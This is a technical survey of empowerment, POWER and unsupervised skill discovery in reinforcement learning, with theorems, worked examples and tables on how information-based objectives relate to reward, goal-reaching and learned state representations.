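Salge, Glackin and Polani hypothesized that an agent motivated only by empowerment will behave in ways that help with many different goals. Ji and colleagues prove that in a finite world with suitably random rewards, more information between skills and future states guarantees a higher minimum return. But they also construct worlds in which an agent can have arbitrarily many bits and gain almost nothing from them.

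### A minimum return for random rewards

Suppose an agent has finished learning its skills when someone gives it a reward function. It has no time to learn anything new, so it runs whichever skill earns the most. If $\rho_z$ is the state occupancy of skill $z$ from the starting state $s_0$, the average of this best return over the reward prior is

$$J(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max_z \sum_s \rho_z(s)\,r(s)\right]$$

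Theorem 4.3 of Ji and colleagues is

$$J(s_0) \ge \frac{I(Z;S_+)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c = \max_{x>0} \frac{\ln(1+x)}{\sqrt{x}} \approx 0.8$$

The information is in nats here. One bit is 0.69 nats, so each bit guarantees a return of about 0.34.

The theorem assumes that each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/b(s)$, where $b$ is a reference distribution, usually uniform. When $b$ is uniform over $n$ states, each reward has variance $n$, and the return of a policy that spends equal time in all states has a standard deviation of 1, which sets the unit for $J$. Because rewards average zero, an agent with only one policy has $J = 0$, so $J$ measures what the agent gains from being able to choose among policies.

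Giving each reward a variance of $1/b$ keeps the result from depending on how finely the states are divided. In a world with two states, each reward has variance 2. If each state is split into two halves and every skill spends equal time in both, the variance of each reward rises to 4 and the distribution of every skill's return stays the same. With a fixed variance of 1, the split would halve the variance of the returns. This does not answer Thorstad's objection about Dreamland, because there the agent can choose among the extra states.

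The proof begins by comparing one skill with the average of all skills. The best skill earns at least as much as the better of these two. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the distance between them, and the sum averages zero under this prior. The difference between the two returns is normally distributed, with standard deviation

$$\|u_z\| = \sqrt{\sum_s \frac{(\rho_z(s) - \bar\rho(s))^2}{b(s)}}$$

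where $\bar\rho$ is the average occupancy. Its average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times this, and half of that gives $J \ge \|u_z\|/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Since this holds for every skill, it also holds for the root mean square of $\|u_z\|$ over all skills.

The remaining step is to show that the information is at most $c$ times the same root mean square. The information is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the label probabilities before and after observing the state. This divergence is at most $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the average squared relative change in those probabilities. By the definition of $c$, $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ is at most $c\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Summing over the states and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives the bound in terms of the distances $\|u_z\|$.

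For example, suppose an agent has two skills that each reliably lead to a different state, and only these two states count. Then $\|u_z\| = 1$ for both skills. The comparison with the average skill guarantees a return of 0.40, and the bound on the information lowers the guarantee to 0.34. The true value of $J$ is 0.80.

The guarantee is therefore less than half the true value even in this favourable case. Ji and colleagues show in small examples that the bound tightens as control becomes more reliable and loosens as the number of skills grows. The table shows the effect of reliability with four targets, when a command works with the stated probability and otherwise sends the agent to a random target.

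| Chance that the command works | Information in bits | Guaranteed return | Actual average best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 1.50 | 0.51 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 2.06 |

The return is proportional to the reliability of the command, but when control is weak, the information is roughly proportional to the square of that reliability. With perfect control, the actual return is 2.3 times the guarantee for two targets, 4.3 times for ten and 11 times for a hundred.

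The theorem also sets a minimum for POWER under this prior. POWER allows the agent an optimal policy for every reward function, which is at least as good as a choice among finished skills. Since rewards average zero, subtracting the starting state's reward makes no difference on average, and the definitions give

$$\gamma\,\text{POWER}(s_0) \ge \frac{\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

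High potential empowerment therefore rules out very low POWER when rewards are random in this way. But a state with more empowerment than another doesn't necessarily have more POWER.

### Reaching a goal on command

A goal can also be a particular state the agent has to reach. In *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) ask why skills that an observer can tell apart should help with such goals. They point out that researchers score goal-reaching in three ways, and look for the information objective that fits each one.

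With a persistent goal, the agent earns a reward for every time step it spends at the goal, and later rewards count for less. With exact timing, it has to be at the goal after exactly $K$ steps. With an opportunity window, it earns a single reward when it first reaches the goal within $K$ steps, and the reward is smaller the later it arrives.

| Kind of goal-reaching | Score for goal $g$ | Matching information |
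|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | $P(S_+ = g)$ | $I(Z;S_+)$ |
| Exact timing | $P(S_K = g)$ | $I(Z;S_K)$ |
| Opportunity window | average of $\gamma^{T_g - 1}$, or 0 if the agent arrives after step $K$ | $I(Z;F)$ |

$T_g$ is the time of first arrival at $g$, and $F$ lists these discounted first-arrival scores for every state. For the persistent goal, $S_+$ leaves out the starting moment.

The best behaviour can differ between the three. In the paper's example, an agent has to cross a river. It can take a bridge, which is slow but safe, or jump, which usually fails and leaves it trapped. Suppose the bridge takes three steps, and a jump succeeds 8% of the time from the starting point and 10% from one step further on. Let $K = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

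- With a persistent goal, the agent should take the bridge, which scores 0.25, compared with 0.08 for jumping at once.
- With exact timing, the bridge takes too long, and the agent should take one step before it jumps, for a score of 0.10.
- With an opportunity window, the agent should jump at once and score 0.08, because waiting for the better jump halves its value to 0.05.

In deterministic worlds, the shortest path is best for both a persistent goal and an opportunity window. If the agent can also wait in every state and early arrival earns no extra reward, one policy is best for both an opportunity window and exact timing.

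### Goal sensitivity

Modirshanechi and colleagues measure control by how much the agent's success depends on the goal it pursues. Let $w(g \mid g')$ be the score for goal $g$ when the agent pursues $g'$. With $N$ equally likely goals, one for each state, the agent's goal sensitivity is

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{g,g'} \left[w(g \mid g) - w(g \mid g')\right]$$

Goal sensitivity is the average gain from pursuing the right goal instead of a randomly chosen one. An agent that ignores its instructions has a goal sensitivity of zero, even in a world it could control.

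For persistent goals and exact timing, the average success rate equals $\mathcal{C} + 1/N$. Whatever goal the agent pursues, it ends up in one of the $N$ states, and a random goal matches that state by chance with probability $1/N$. From the centre of the slip-free corridor, the agent can reach five of the nine cells in two steps, so with exact timing its best success rate is 5/9 and its goal sensitivity is $5/9 - 1/9 = 4/9$.

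In deterministic worlds, this determines empowerment. If $\mathcal{C}^*$ is the highest goal sensitivity available from a state under exact timing, Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that

$$\mathcal{E} = \log_2(1 + N\,\mathcal{C}^*)$$

For the centre of the corridor, this gives $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, as before.

Empowerment guarantees a minimum success rate even when moves are unreliable. This follows from the description of empowerment as a radius. Let $m(s)$ be the agent's best chance of ending in state $s$, and let $M$ be the sum of these chances over all $N$ states. The best average success rate is then $M/N$. Let the centre be the distribution $q(s) = m(s)/M$. No policy gives any state more than $M$ times its probability under $q$, so no reachable distribution diverges from $q$ by more than $\log_2 M$ bits. Empowerment is the smallest radius over all possible centres, so it is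 at most $\log_2 M$, and the best average success rate is at least $2^{\mathcal{E}}/N$.

In the corridor where half of all steps fail, an agent that reacts to failures has 1.06 bits of empowerment at the centre. This guarantees a success rate of at least 23% over the nine possible goals. Its actual best rate is 33%, because it can reach its own cell with certainty, each neighbouring cell with probability 0.75 and each outer cell with probability 0.25.

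Goal sensitivity is a less reliable guide for the opportunity window, because an agent can raise it by becoming worse at reaching goals it is not pursuing. For example, if the safest route to one goal passes through a second goal, a riskier route that avoids the second goal can have a higher goal sensitivity and a lower success rate.

### From recognisable skills to success

To connect skill learning with goal-reaching, Modirshanechi and colleagues treat the goal $G$ as a message and the outcome as what an observer receives. For persistent goals and exact timing, a success rate of $x$ guarantees that the outcome reveals at least

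$$\log_2 N - h(x) - (1-x)\log_2(N-1)$$

bits about the goal, where $h(x)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $x$. There is also an upper limit, which rises with $x$. It requires the agent to be at least as good at each goal when pursuing that goal as when pursuing any other. An agent can meet this condition by choosing, for each goal, the skill with the highest score. The upper limit is what makes information useful as a training objective, because an outcome that reveals many bits about the goal then implies a minimum success rate.

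Suppose the agent is in the centre of the slip-free corridor and goes to the nearest cell within reach whenever its goal is too far away. It succeeds for five of the nine goals (56%), and its final cell gives 2.11 bits of information about the goal. The same success rate is possible with anything from 0.85 to 2.28 bits, and 2.11 bits guarantees only that the success rate is at least 48%.

The result for the opportunity window is weaker. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove only that the information is at least $2\mathcal{C}^2$ nats, so high goal sensitivity guarantees some information. Skill learning needs high information to guarantee success, and this bound does not provide that guarantee. They prove an upper limit only under three additional assumptions, one of which restricts how much the arrival times at other states reveal about the goal. None of the existing methods they discuss uses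 the matching information in the table, though VALOR, which uses the whole trajectory, comes closest. They leave open which objective would best suit this kind of goal-reaching.

The information can also change when the agent starts using its skills. In training it usually draws all labels equally often, but a set of tasks may need some skills far more than others. If each skill serves the same number of goals, the information stays the same. In the corridor example, the skills for cells 3 and 7 each serve three goals and the other three skills serve one each, which lowers the information from 2.32 to 2.11 bits. The paper's general bound allows a loss of 2.6 bits here, more than the skills carry in total, so it is of little use when skills are used this unevenly. Uneven use is still a reasonable concern. Modirshanechi and colleagues warn that adding more distinct skills, as VALOR does during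 training, may not help if the agent seldom selects the new ones.

### Different routes to the same cell

If the training objective doesn't match the goals, all of the information can be useless. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe skills that take different paths in a deterministic world but end in the same state. Each path identifies its skill perfectly, so the skills get the highest possible score under a trajectory objective, but their goal sensitivity under exact timing is zero.

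In the corridor, the sequences "stay, stay", "left, right" and "right, left" all start and end in cell 5. If the agent uses them equally often, their trajectories carry 1.58 bits about the label and their final cells carry none. When the agent must be in the goal cell exactly after two steps, it succeeds for one goal in nine, the same as an agent with a single policy. When it has a two-step opportunity window and no penalty for later arrival, it succeeds for three of the nine, because it can also reach goals in cells 4 and 6 by passing through them.

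Turner and colleagues suggest that one might repair empowerment by measuring the channel capacity from policies to whole trajectories instead of to a single later state. This would capture differences that a fixed horizon misses, but like VALOR's objective, it would also count every distinguishable route.

### Two reliable targets or three unreliable ones

Even with a matching objective and no preference among states, more bits can mean worse results. Suppose an agent can start in state A or state B. From A, it can always reach whichever of two end states it chooses. From B, it can aim at any of three end states, reaching its target with probability 0.85 and otherwise landing in one of the other two with equal probability.

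| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of hitting the target | 1 | 0.85 |
| Empowerment in bits | 1 | 0.825 |
| Average best reward, with independent uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.694 |
| Success rate, if the goal is any of the five end states | 0.40 | 0.51 |

At B, the three targets would give 1.585 bits of empowerment if every attempt worked, but misses leave 0.760 bits of uncertainty about where the agent lands, so the actual figure is 0.825 bits. The highest of three uniform rewards averages 0.75, and the other two average 0.375. The agent aims for the highest, so it earns $0.85 \times 0.75 + 0.15 \times 0.375 = 0.694$ on average. This is also the POWER of state B, because the agent reaches its end state in one step and stays there.

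The measures disagree because a miss affects them differently. A miss lowers empowerment because it looks like a successful attempt at another target, which makes the agent's choice harder to infer. It reduces the reward only by the difference between the best target and the one the agent hits, and the third target raises the best reward available. An agent that seeks potential empowerment would go to A, although B leaves it better prepared for an unknown reward.

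The two measures rank A and B differently for every hit rate between about 78% and 90%, where B has less empowerment but more POWER. Below that range A is better by both measures, and above it B is.

Ji and colleagues give a similar example in which the agent hits each of three targets with probability 23/30, or about 77%. The three targets give 0.57 bits of control and an average best return of 0.95, while two reliable targets give 1 bit and a return of 0.80. This reversal depends on how they scale the rewards. They treat the two cases as separate worlds, so each reward has variance 3 in the world with three targets and variance 2 in the other. If all rewards had the same variance, the average best return would be 0.55 standard deviations with three targets and 0.56 with two, so there would be no reversal. With a hit rate of 85%, the three targets give 0.66 standard deviations, and the reversal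 no longer depends on the scaling.

### Many bits in a small space

The disagreement has no limit when states are continuous. Ji and colleagues first consider an agent that can move in one step to any of $K$ absorbing states. With probability $1-\gamma$, the agent stops before it moves, and its position then gives no information about its skill. The skills therefore carry $\gamma \log_2 K$ bits, which is 9 bits when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $K = 1{,}024$. If the targets form a continuous line, the information is infinite (Proposition G.1).

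In Proposition G.2, all of these targets lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one point. Suppose the reward changes by at most one unit per metre. Then the average rewards of any two skills differ by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. If the targets all lie within a millimetre of the point and $\gamma = 0.9$, the choice of skill can change the average reward by at most 0.0018, even if there are infinitely many targets.

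Theorem 4.3 does not apply here because its prior gives every state an independent reward. Under that prior, two states a thousandth of a millimetre apart could have unrelated rewards, so adding targets would always raise the best reward available to the agent. With a smooth reward function, states that close together have similar rewards.

How much fine control matters depends on the task. A reward for walking to a place is smooth, so a robot gains little from choosing among a thousand positions within a millimetre. A reward for unlocking a door jumps from 0 to 1 at a particular key angle, so a small movement near that angle can decide the outcome. Sensor noise keeps empowerment finite, but the size of the noise need not match the size of the differences that matter to a task. LSD and METRA address the same problem during training, through distance constraints.

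### Control over things that no task rewards

Theorem 4.3 also assumes that rewards vary equally in all directions. Ji and colleagues relax this by letting the scaled rewards $\sqrt{b(s)}\,r(s)$ have any covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the rewards of different states vary and how far they vary together. By Proposition H.1, the guarantee becomes

$$J(s_0) \ge \sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}\;\frac{I(Z;S_+)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

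where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix, is the variance in the direction in which rewards vary least.

This condition is hard to meet. If two states get the same reward in every task, $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is zero (with a uniform reference distribution) and the guarantee no longer holds. Most practical sets of tasks ignore some difference between states, such as the colour of a wall. The agent may still do well on these tasks, but its number of bits doesn't guarantee that it will.

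Proposition H.2 shows that, for any number of skills $K$, there is a world in which the skills carry $\gamma \log_2 K$ bits and a prior under which the benefit $J$ is exactly zero. For example, the agent can choose among $K$ targets, but every task gives all of them the same reward. That shared reward can vary by any amount from task to task, and the agent still has no reason to prefer one skill to another.

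In this case the agent has no better skills to learn, but the information objective can also leave out useful ones. In the earlier example with three actions, it omits the action that best reaches state 3. If every later task concerns state 3, the two learned skills work equally well, and only the omitted one would have done better.

The same problem affects the choice of where to wait for a task. An agent that seeks empowerment would rather wait at the television with a button for each picture than at a workbench where it can put a tool in one of two places, even if all of its tasks involve the tool.

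Modirshanechi and colleagues find a milder version of this effect when goals are not equally likely. For persistent goals and exact timing, they adjust goal sensitivity to the goal probabilities. They prove that an agent that maximizes this adjusted sensitivity falls short of the best success rate by at most the difference between the largest and smallest goal probabilities. If nine goals have probabilities between 10% and 12%, the shortfall is at most two percentage points. If one goal has a probability of 90% and the other eight have 1.25% each, the bound allows a shortfall of almost 89 points.

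### When the two measures agree

Empowerment and POWER give the same ranking under fairly specific assumptions. The world is finite, every move is reliable, and the agent has enough time to reach its destination and stay there. Only the destination matters, and the rewards of different states are independent draws from the same distribution. Both measures then depend only on the number of reachable destinations $K$ and rise with it. The success rate over $N$ equally likely goals is $K/N$, so it also rises with $K$.

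The agreement also holds in some unreliable worlds. Suppose the options at one state contain a copy of those at another, in the sense used in Turner and colleagues' theorems. Relabeling states does not change any Kullback-Leibler divergence, and adding options cannot shrink the smallest ball that contains them all. The state with the larger set of options therefore has at least as much potential empowerment. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, that state also has at least as much POWER. The reversal is possible because state A has no third target and state B has no target that the agent can hit every time, so neither state's options contain a copy of the other's.

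When one set of skills offers more options but another is more reliable, their ranking depends on what the tasks reward. Modirshanechi and colleagues add that practical goals often depend on only part of the state, such as a robot's location but not its speed. For such goals, they suggest measuring the information $I(Z;\phi(S'))$, where $S'$ is the outcome and the function $\phi$ keeps only the features that the goals depend on.

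## Which features of the state the objectives keep

Measuring $I(Z;\phi(S'))$ requires knowing in advance which features the goals depend on. Skill discovery can also learn features by itself, because the classifier that infers the skill label needs only part of what the agent observes. An encoder is a network that turns an observation into a description, usually a short vector, that a planner or a later policy can use instead of the raw observation.

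Suppose a robot has three skills, which push a block to the left, leave it in the middle, or push it to the right. Beside the block, a screen flickers at random among ten pictures. If $b$ is the block's final position and $e$ the final picture, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(z \mid b, e) = \frac{p(z)\,p(b \mid z)\,p(e)}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,p(b \mid z')\,p(e)} = \frac{p(z)\,p(b \mid z)}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,p(b \mid z')}$$

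The picture has the same probability under every skill, so it doesn't help the classifier tell skills apart. The classifier needs only three codes for the 30 possible states, one for each block position. An encoder that had to reconstruct the whole observation would need 3.32 bits for the picture and 1.58 for the block.

### Describing the start and the result

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, turn this observation into a definition. Their classifier receives both the starting state $s_0$ and a later state $s_+$, each through its own encoder:

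$$q(z \mid \phi(s_0), \psi(s_+))$$

$\phi$ is called the forward representation and $\psi$ the backward representation. The pair is minimal if the classifier predicts the label as well from these representations as it could from the full states, and if two states share a vector exactly when swapping one for the other never changes the prediction.

The forward representation groups starting states that offer the same possibilities, such as two identical positions in a maze with differently coloured walls. The backward representation groups states by how the agent reaches them. If a door is open half the time whatever the agent does, "at the open door" and "at the locked door" give the same information about the skill, so they share a backward vector, but their forward vectors differ because the open door leads to more places.

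Existing methods generally use one encoder for both roles. In a small example, Bastankhah and colleagues considered two states that have the same future but result from different choices at an earlier state A. When they forced the two states to also share a backward vector, empowerment at A fell from 0.69 nats (1 bit) to zero. A single encoder can avoid this loss by representing the two states differently, but then it no longer gives a minimal description of the start.

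### States that differ only in how actions are labelled

Suppose button A makes a game character jump and button B makes it crouch, and a second version of the game swaps the buttons. Theorem 5.1 of Bastankhah and colleagues covers pairs of states like these, where every action in one state has a counterpart in the other with the same results. Under the theorem, the two states have the same forward representation, and each skill takes corresponding actions in both, so a "jump" skill would press A in the first version and B in the second.

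The proof uses the polytope of state occupancies. If a skill jumps in one state, crouches in the other, and passes through both, its occupancy lies between those of the skill that always jumps and the skill that always crouches. The information objective uses only the polytope's corners, so it leaves out the mixed skill.

This reasoning does not apply if the agent never encounters both versions in the same episode. One skill could then jump in the first version and crouch in the second, while another did the opposite. The classifier is given the starting state, so it could still identify both skills, and they would carry just as much information. But the forward representation would have to record which version the agent was in.

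In one of the paper's experiments, a point-shaped robot entered one of two rooms at random at the start of each episode. In the second room, every action had twice the effect but half the range. During training, the vectors for matching positions in the two rooms quickly became similar, so the network learned the consistent solution even though another solution was equally good.

### Dropping what the skills cannot change

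For the flickering screen, Bastankhah and colleagues divide the state into three parts that change according to

$$p(s' \mid s, a) = p(y' \mid y, w, a)\; p(w' \mid w)\; p(e' \mid e)$$

The agent can influence $y$, such as the block's position. It cannot influence $w$, such as ice on the floor, but $w$ affects what its actions do to $y$. The agent also cannot influence $e$, the picture on the screen, and $e$ does not affect $y$.

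The paper proves that some skill set with the maximum information ignores $e$ completely, but other such sets may use it. For example, one skill could push the block left if the first picture is bright and right if it is dark, while a second skill does the reverse. To exclude such cases, the paper assumes that, among policies with the same occupancies, the agent uses the one whose actions reveal least about the state. This assumption is slightly too weak, because the two skills in the example have different occupancies from "always left" and "always right". The assumption would have to compare whole skill sets to exclude them.

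In their experiments, the encoder ignored noise without any such rule. They trained METRA on a point-shaped robot in a maze, on the ant, and on the kitchen seen through a camera. They added 5 time-correlated noise inputs to the maze robot's 2 inputs, 10 to the ant's 29, and a 10 by 10 block of noisy pixels, also correlated over time, to the kitchen's images. They then varied one input at a time and recorded how much METRA's $\phi$ changed. In all three environments, the variance of $\phi$ was about 1,000 times larger or more for the real inputs than for the noise. A second policy that received only $\phi$ also earned more reward than one that received the raw, noisy observation.

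METRA's latent space, the space of the vectors $\phi(s)$, leaves out noise. Changes in $\phi$ that track noise would add no reward on average and would use up part of the limit on how much $\phi$ can change in each step. In the maze, a linear formula could recover the robot's two coordinates from $\phi$ almost perfectly.

However, the maze robot has only those two coordinates, so this test does not show that METRA keeps every controllable feature of a more complex robot. With two-dimensional labels, $\phi$ can encode the ant's position on the floor but can hardly encode its joint angles as well. The experiments also test the theorems only indirectly, because the theorems concern exact mutual information and METRA's policy maximises a different reward.

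Learning from existing data filters out noise less reliably. AC-State (Lamb et al., 2022) learns an encoder by predicting the first action the agent took on the way from one observation to a later one. If the agent reacted to noise while collecting the data, the noise helps predict that action. When Bastankhah and colleagues made the data-collecting policy depend more on noise, AC-State's encoder kept more of the noise.

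### Measuring skills through the encoder

An encoder can also help measure how diverse a skill set is. To calculate the information between skills and states for a new skill set, an agent needs to know where each skill would lead. Earlier methods use a simulator or a learned model of the environment, which has to predict every detail of the next observation. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) instead uses a model that predicts only the encoder's vector.

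The objective has two terms. The first rewards skills whose predicted vectors identify the skill's label. Alone, it could reward a model for predicting different vectors for skills that have the same effect. The second term therefore keeps the predictions close to the encodings of the states that actually follow. In one test, the background was a QR code that changed at every step. A full model would have to predict the code, but the latent model can leave it out. One reported skill set carries 8.6 nats, equivalent to about 5,400 distinguishable skills. The method is limited to short, fixed action sequences, so these skills cannot react to what happens during execution.

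In a later paper by the same researchers, *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment* (2025), the skills themselves act on the encoder's output. According to the paper, merging the wrong observations then makes skills harder to distinguish. In the nine-cell corridor without slips, an agent that sees its cell has 2.09 bits of two-step empowerment on average. If the encoder gives all nine cells the same vector, the agent can't tell which cell it is in. Moving right twice from cell 1 and moving left twice from cell 5 both end in cell 3, and the label carries only about 0.45 bits.

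Levy and colleagues prove that no encoder gives the agent more empowerment on average than one that keeps a sufficient statistic, which is everything in the current observation that helps predict the next one for a given action. A coarser encoder may do equally well, since the agent loses no skills when the encoder drops a flickering picture.

They also dispute that mutual information cannot produce large skill sets in continuous worlds. They argue that earlier methods failed because the classifier covered only the current skills, so it underestimated the mutual information of very different skill sets. Their classifier also receives the parameters of the skill policy being evaluated. A second policy proposes these parameters and receives the estimated mutual information as its reward. They report learning significantly larger skill sets than leading methods did, which suggests that plain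 mutual information performed poorly partly because of how researchers estimated it.

### Losing the weather

First, a control-based description can fail by leaving out something that matters but that the agent cannot influence. Suppose a delivery robot should leave parcels on the porch in dry weather and in the shed when it rains. It can reach both places equally well in any weather, so rain has no effect on its skills and a minimal encoder drops it. If it rains 30% of the time, a policy that receives only the encoder's output can choose the right place at most 70% of the time. Bastankhah and colleagues' guarantee covers only rewards that do not depend on $e$, so it excludes this task.

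If rain makes some skills fail, the forward representation usually keeps whether it is raining, but not always. In the earlier example with three actions, the information objective used A and B but never C, and C reached state 3 with probability 0.2. Suppose that example describes rainy weather, and that in dry weather C reaches state 3 with probability 0.3 and each of the other two states with probability 0.35. The objective still leaves out C, so the representation is the same in both kinds of weather. A planner that needed to reach state 3 could not tell from it that waiting for the rain to stop would improve its chances.

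Bastankhah and colleagues prove that such losses can occur, although the loss in their example is harmless because a mixture of the remaining actions can replace the unused one. They also give conditions under which the backward representation keeps every relevant feature. The relevant part of the state must change deterministically, and for any two of its values there must be a starting state from which the agent can reach both in the same number of steps. Changing weather that the agent cannot influence fails to meet both conditions. If it changes deterministically, the starting state fixes the weather $n$ steps later, so no starting state can lead to both rain and sunshine after $n$ steps. The guarantee therefore applies only where the agent controls everything relevant that varies.

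### Keeping the jitter

The opposite failure is to keep a feature the agent can control but has no use for. Suppose a robot arm can hold one joint at any of 16 distinguishable angles and can put a tool in either of two places. A separate skill for each of the 32 combinations would score 5 bits. With only 16 skill labels, the highest possible score is 4 bits, which the arm can reach with one skill for each angle while never touching the tool. The minimal description then keeps the joint angle and drops the tool. Eight angles combined with both tool positions would also give 4 bits, so the objective scores the two skill sets equally.

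METRA favours features that take many steps to change, so it is less likely to keep the joint angle but may also drop the angle of a key.

### What can put the right features back

If the encoder discards information about the weather, the simplest fix is to give the later policy the full observation as well as the encoder's vector. The policy can then use information about rain, but it has to learn which of the other inputs are noise.

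Another approach, bisimulation, treats two states as equivalent if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities. It would keep the rain in the parcel task, but it can drop features that don't affect the current reward. When Bastankhah and colleagues rewarded a maze robot only for its horizontal position, a bisimulation encoder became much less sensitive to the robot's vertical position. The encoder also picked up noise that was correlated over time, because its training includes predicting the next state. Denoised MDPs, a 2022 method by Wang and colleagues, separates the features that the agent controls from those that affect the reward. It could preserve the weather, but it needs a model of the full environment before it can remove anything.

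For useless detail, designers who know which features matter can restrict what the classifier receives, as Eysenbach and colleagues did with the ant.

### Concepts that make more goals achievable

Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, ask which concepts an agent should have in its model of the world. They call ordinary empowerment "environmental" and define representational empowerment as control over the agent's own model. The input to the channel is a sequence of edits $U$, such as adding or removing a concept, and the output is the later model $M_T$, including a library of concepts that the agent carries from task to task:

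$$\mathcal{R}(m) = \max_{p(u)} I(U; M_T \mid M_0 = m)$$

This measure also rewards useless variety. If eight edits produce eight different models that all lead to the same behaviour, its value is 3 bits. Dai and colleagues therefore replace $M_T$ with a list of the goals the agent achieves when it plans with that model. If the agent achieves the same goals with all eight models, the value is zero.

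To choose individual concepts, the researchers use a simpler score, the number of achievable goals minus a penalty for each concept. They prove that if the penalty is small enough, the best model achieves as many goals as any model could, and every concept in it affects at least one goal. The parcel robot would keep the concept of rain, and the arm would drop the joint angle if no goal depended on it. This fixes both failures, but the agent now needs a set of goals. The pruning also results from the goals and the penalty, and the researchers state that this score does not estimate channel capacity.

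An experiment tested the idea with 70 people, who had to work out how changing one flask affected others. At each step, participants chose to see the results on a scale with two, four or eight levels, and finer scales were noisier. They chose the four-level scale 43% of the time, the eight-level scale 38% and the two-level scale 19%. Representational empowerment predicted these choices better than environmental empowerment or information gain did. People who used the four-level scale more often tended to achieve more goals, but the correlation was weak (0.24).

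In simulations of a similar task, environmental empowerment was highest at the finest scale at every noise setting, because it counts more levels as more states. The researchers scored agents on how well they recovered the causal links, where 1 is perfect. Agents did best on new tasks, scoring 0.70, when they used representational empowerment to choose which scale to represent and environmental empowerment to choose which flask to act on. The score fell to 0.38 when they chose the scale at random and to 0.12 when they used environmental empowerment for both choices.

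In a third experiment, a language model proposed concepts for planning in two kinds of grid world. An agent that selected among these concepts with the goal-based score succeeded on 47% and 48% of new tasks, while an agent that kept every reliable proposal succeeded on 3% and 6%. These are averages over three runs, and Dai and colleagues call the results preliminary.

Every method failed on one kind of new task, which required placing one object next to another and then doing the same with a second pair. The language model's practice goals involved only single objects or the agent's own state. Even when the model proposed the concept "next to", none of these goals depended on it, so the concept received no credit. An agent whose practice goals never depended on the weather would drop the concept of rain for the same reason.

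## What learned skills add to a planner with limited search

Empowerment and POWER measure what an agent could do with the best policies its situation allows. A planner with limited search finds only some of those policies, so its control consists of the outcomes it can find within its search budget and then produce.

If the planner can examine only a set of plans $\mathcal{P}_B$, where $B$ is the budget, one can write its control as the capacity of a smaller channel:

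$$\mathcal{E}_B(s) = \max_{p(u),\; u \in \mathcal{P}_B} I(U;S')$$

Here $U$ is the plan the agent carries out from state $s$, and $S'$ is the state where the plan ends. If moves never fail, $\mathcal{E}_B$ is the logarithm of the number of different states where the plans end. Learning a skill changes which plans are in the set, but doesn't change the world or the agent's body.

### POWER for an agent that misses good policies

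POWER has the same problem. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but a person who cannot tell which ticket that is has no power to win in any ordinary sense. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy with a function $\text{pol}$. For each reward function $R$, this function returns, informally, the best policy that the agent knows. For a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the definition is

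$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}(s) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}_{R,\,s'}\left[V_R^{\text{pol}(R)}(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ under the policy $\text{pol}(R)$, and $V$ is the value of continuing with that policy. If $\text{pol}$ always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

In their example, an agent has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. From the start, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, another leads to a fourth, and the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that learns by trying actions at random soon finds three of the five final states but will almost certainly never find the two that each depend on a single action. The table gives each agent's POWER for independent uniform rewards and a discount factor close to 1.

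| What the agent knows | Start | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, so it acts at random | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| how to reach three final states | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| how to reach all five | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.750 |

An agent has more POWER on the right than on the left if it knows how to reach all five final states, but less if it knows how to reach only three. Empowerment shows the same reversal. The state on the right offers $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of potential empowerment, but an agent that can find only one outcome there has 0 bits. Learning a skill that performs one of the two rare actions would raise the agent's POWER on the right from 0.5 to 0.667. Turner and colleagues note that a bounded agent can gain power by improving $\text{pol}$ as well as by moving to a better state, and learning a skill is one way to improve $\text{pol}$.

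Turner discusses the same idea in *Power as Easily Exploitable Opportunities*, a talk he published online as TurnTrout. He imagines a person about to be shot by a dozen soldiers. The person's average optimal value may still be high, because some strange series of twitches might incapacitate everyone who sees it, and every optimal policy would begin with those twitches. Turner suggests measuring power instead by how well a particular learning algorithm, such as one at human level, could achieve many goals from this situation. The person could not work out the right twitches and so has little power.

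An audience member asked how to determine which policies an agent can find. Turner suggested giving the algorithm a limited history of observations or stopping its search after a certain time, but said he had no clean answer yet. Another objection was that a trained agent may have no separate component that holds its goal, so it is hard to determine how well it would do with a different goal. Both problems are easier for a planner that examines a fixed number of plans, because its search limit is explicit and one can give it any reward function.

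### Counting cells in an open grid

Suppose an agent on an open grid can stay or move one cell up, down, left or right, and its planner examines every sequence of three choices. The $5^3 = 125$ sequences end in only 25 different cells, because many sequences make the same moves in a different order or undo their own moves. The table shows what happens if the planner looks one choice further ahead or the agent has different skills.

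| Available choices | Choices per plan | Sequences | Final cells | Bits | Farthest cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay and unit moves | 3 | 125 | 25 | 4.64 | 3 |
| stay and unit moves | 4 | 625 | 41 | 5.36 | 4 |
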